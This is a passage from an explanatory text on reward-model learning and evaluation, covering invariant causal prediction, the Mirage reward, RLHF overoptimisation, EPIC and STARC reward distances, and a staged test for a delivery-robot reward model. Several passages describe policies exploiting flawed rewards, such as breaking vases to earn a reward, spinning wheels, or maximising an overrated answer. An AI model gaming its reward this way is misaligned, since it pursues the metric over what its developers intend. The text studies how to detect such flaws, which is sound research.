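The loss reward would also be dangerous outside a simulator. If customers took off 5 points for a broken vase and the model didn't predict that penalty, breaking vases would be a good way to earn the loss reward.

### Training in several environments

An engineer can also change the surroundings instead of relying on the agent to explore. *Invariant causal prediction* looks for a set of variables from which one linear predictor works equally well in every environment. Suppose the blue tiles are near the door in one building and near the starting point in another. A predictor based on floor colour then needs a positive weight in the first building and a negative one in the second, so no single predictor of this kind works in both. A predictor based on distance and the squared commands works in both buildings with the same weights.

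Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied this method to find the reward's ancestors. When the reward and the dynamics are linear, the data identify the right set if the environments differ enough to reveal the causes of each ancestor. Their counterexample is a variable with the same value in every training environment. If all the training buildings have white walls, a set that includes wall colour passes as easily as one that doesn't, and a predictor that uses wall colour may fail in a building with green walls. The method can also leave out a vase that is intact in every building, just as a CMI test would.

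The bisimulation theorem also requires that changes between environments affect only variables that are not ancestors of the reward, so retiling a corridor is fine. If batteries drain faster in one building, the method will still find the right variables, but the theorem will not apply. It requires robots with the same distance, speed and charge to be interchangeable, and two such robots will have different futures if they are in different buildings.

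The search time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The delivery robot's five state variables have 32 possible subsets, while Ant's 111 have more than 10³³. For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to compress the state and a classifier to predict which environment the data came from. The network learns to make the classifier fail, much as the adversarial model for human preferences hides the rater's objective.

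They tested this on a cart that has to swing a pole upright. They added a misleading variable that equaled one of the real variables in the first training environment, twice that variable in the second, and three times it in the test environment. They also added noise to the real variable, which made the misleading one more attractive to rely on. Over ten runs, their method lost much less performance in the test environment than ordinary soft actor-critic trained on both training environments together.

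### Small prediction errors and large losses

A reward model built with better evidence still needs testing. Tien and colleagues found that accurate predictions on recorded data don't guarantee a good policy. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about every delivery plan except one, which appears once in 100,000 recordings. That plan is worth −20, but the model predicts 11, and the best plan is worth 10. The mean squared error is only 31²/100,000, or about 0.01, but a policy that maximises the predicted reward will always choose the bad plan, with a regret of 30.

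In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) deliberately built a reward with this flaw. In their maze, a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. The reward, called Mirage, equals the true reward except near one spot far from the usual route, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Experts hardly ever go near that spot, so Mirage is almost indistinguishable from the true reward on an expert's data. Policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

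Language models have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons can't guarantee good results, because training moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the data. Developers usually limit this movement with a penalty for straying from a reference model. The ideal policy under such a penalty picks each answer with probability proportional to

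reference probability × exp(predicted reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, overrating an answer by 5 points makes it about 148 times as likely relative to the others. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore weights prediction errors exponentially in this way and derives limits on regret from the weighted error.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead corrects the reward model during training. After every few policy updates, it retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers the current policy is more likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chat. But reweighting can't supply evidence about answers nobody has compared, just as reweighting the expert's records wouldn't help if none of them came near the mirage.

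### Distances between reward functions

If the true reward function is available, as it is in benchmarks, researchers can compare it with the learned one directly. Subtracting one from the other is a poor test, since doubling every reward or adding potential shaping changes the numbers but not the best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC to ignore both changes. It first replaces each reward with

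R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where the capital letters inside the brackets are randomly drawn states and actions. Any potential in the reward cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

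A small distance provably limits regret, provided that the comparison data cover what the trained policies will do. If a policy makes some transition K times as often as that transition appears in the data, the limit on regret is at least K times looser. The maze results, whose columns differ only in which policy collected the comparison data, show why coverage matters.

| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return after training |
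|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than both learned rewards on data from either the random policy or the expert alone. Only data from a mixture of the two reveals its flaws, because the expert gets past the wall and the random actions then move the point off the usual route.

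Covering every transition is not a good solution either. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) had also noted that EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, where a learned reward may be meaningless. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a version of EPIC that works better with sparse samples.

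*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the environment's dynamics to define a family of distances between reward functions. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret relative to the range of possible returns. EPIC lacks this guarantee because its bound is relative to the size of the rewards, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return. In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

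In larger environments, sampling errors can make estimates of STARC distances very inaccurate. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the actual distance is 0. Their estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, so they can show which of two reward models is closer to the true reward.

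STARC and EPIC distances differ for the delivery robot's shaped reward, which led it to spin its wheels on the polished floor. With discounting, the STARC distance between the shaped and original rewards would be 0 for the original corridor, because the two rewards rank all policies the same way there, but above 0 for the polished floor. The EPIC distance doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it would generally be above 0 for both. An engineer who expects the building to change should use EPIC, or compute STARC for each kind of floor.

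No distance can reveal something missing from the reward used as the reference, such as the vase in the coded reward.

### A test for a masked reward model

When nobody has written down the intended goal, human judgment has to replace the reference reward. An engineer could test a masked reward model in three stages, starting with the variables the mask leaves out.

In the first stage, a simulator changes one excluded variable at a time and people judge the outcomes. The delivery robot has four excluded state variables. The judges should see pairs of complete runs with the same predicted return. Otherwise they might object to a low battery only because the parcel arrives late, which the reward already covers.

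| Excluded variable | Pair of runs | Plausible judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Floor colour | blue or grey tiles at the door | no difference |
| Battery | returns with 80% or 20% charge | no difference, unless another delivery is due |
| Speed | passes a person slowly or fast | fast is worse |
| Vase | intact or broken | broken is worse |

The changes should go beyond the values in the training data, since Tien and colleagues' Reacher policy failed at joint speeds beyond those in the recordings. They should also cover different situations, because speed may matter only when somebody is in the corridor. If 30 people see no difference, up to about 10% of people might still mind (with 95% confidence). The engineer should change objects in the simulated corridor as well as variables on the list, or the changes will never involve a vase that the robot can't sense.

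When a reward model excludes hundreds of variables, the engineer could change many at once and split the group only if people object. Finding one important variable among 371 would then take about nine rounds of questions. This works for variables such as wall colours and background objects, but changing dozens of a humanoid robot's joint angles at once would produce runs that nobody could judge.

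In the second stage, the engineer corrects the reward signal to cover whatever people objected to, and learns the reward model again.

The third stage is to freeze the new reward model, train a policy on it from scratch and measure the policy's true reward, using either human judgements or a simulator's full scoring rule. A new policy is needed because one trained alongside the reward model can perform well even when the reward model is faulty. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, two policies trained alongside their reward models had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on those reward models got −27.3 and −30.7. GRD also trains its policy alongside its reward model, so its high returns don't show that the learned reward would work for a new policy.

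The engineer should repeat the third stage in a changed environment. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who likes outcome A best, then B, then C, and a reward model that ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on that model reaches A and looks perfect until A becomes impossible, and then it goes to C instead of B. To look for such mistakes in the delivery robot, the engineer could simply block its usual route or polish part of the floor.
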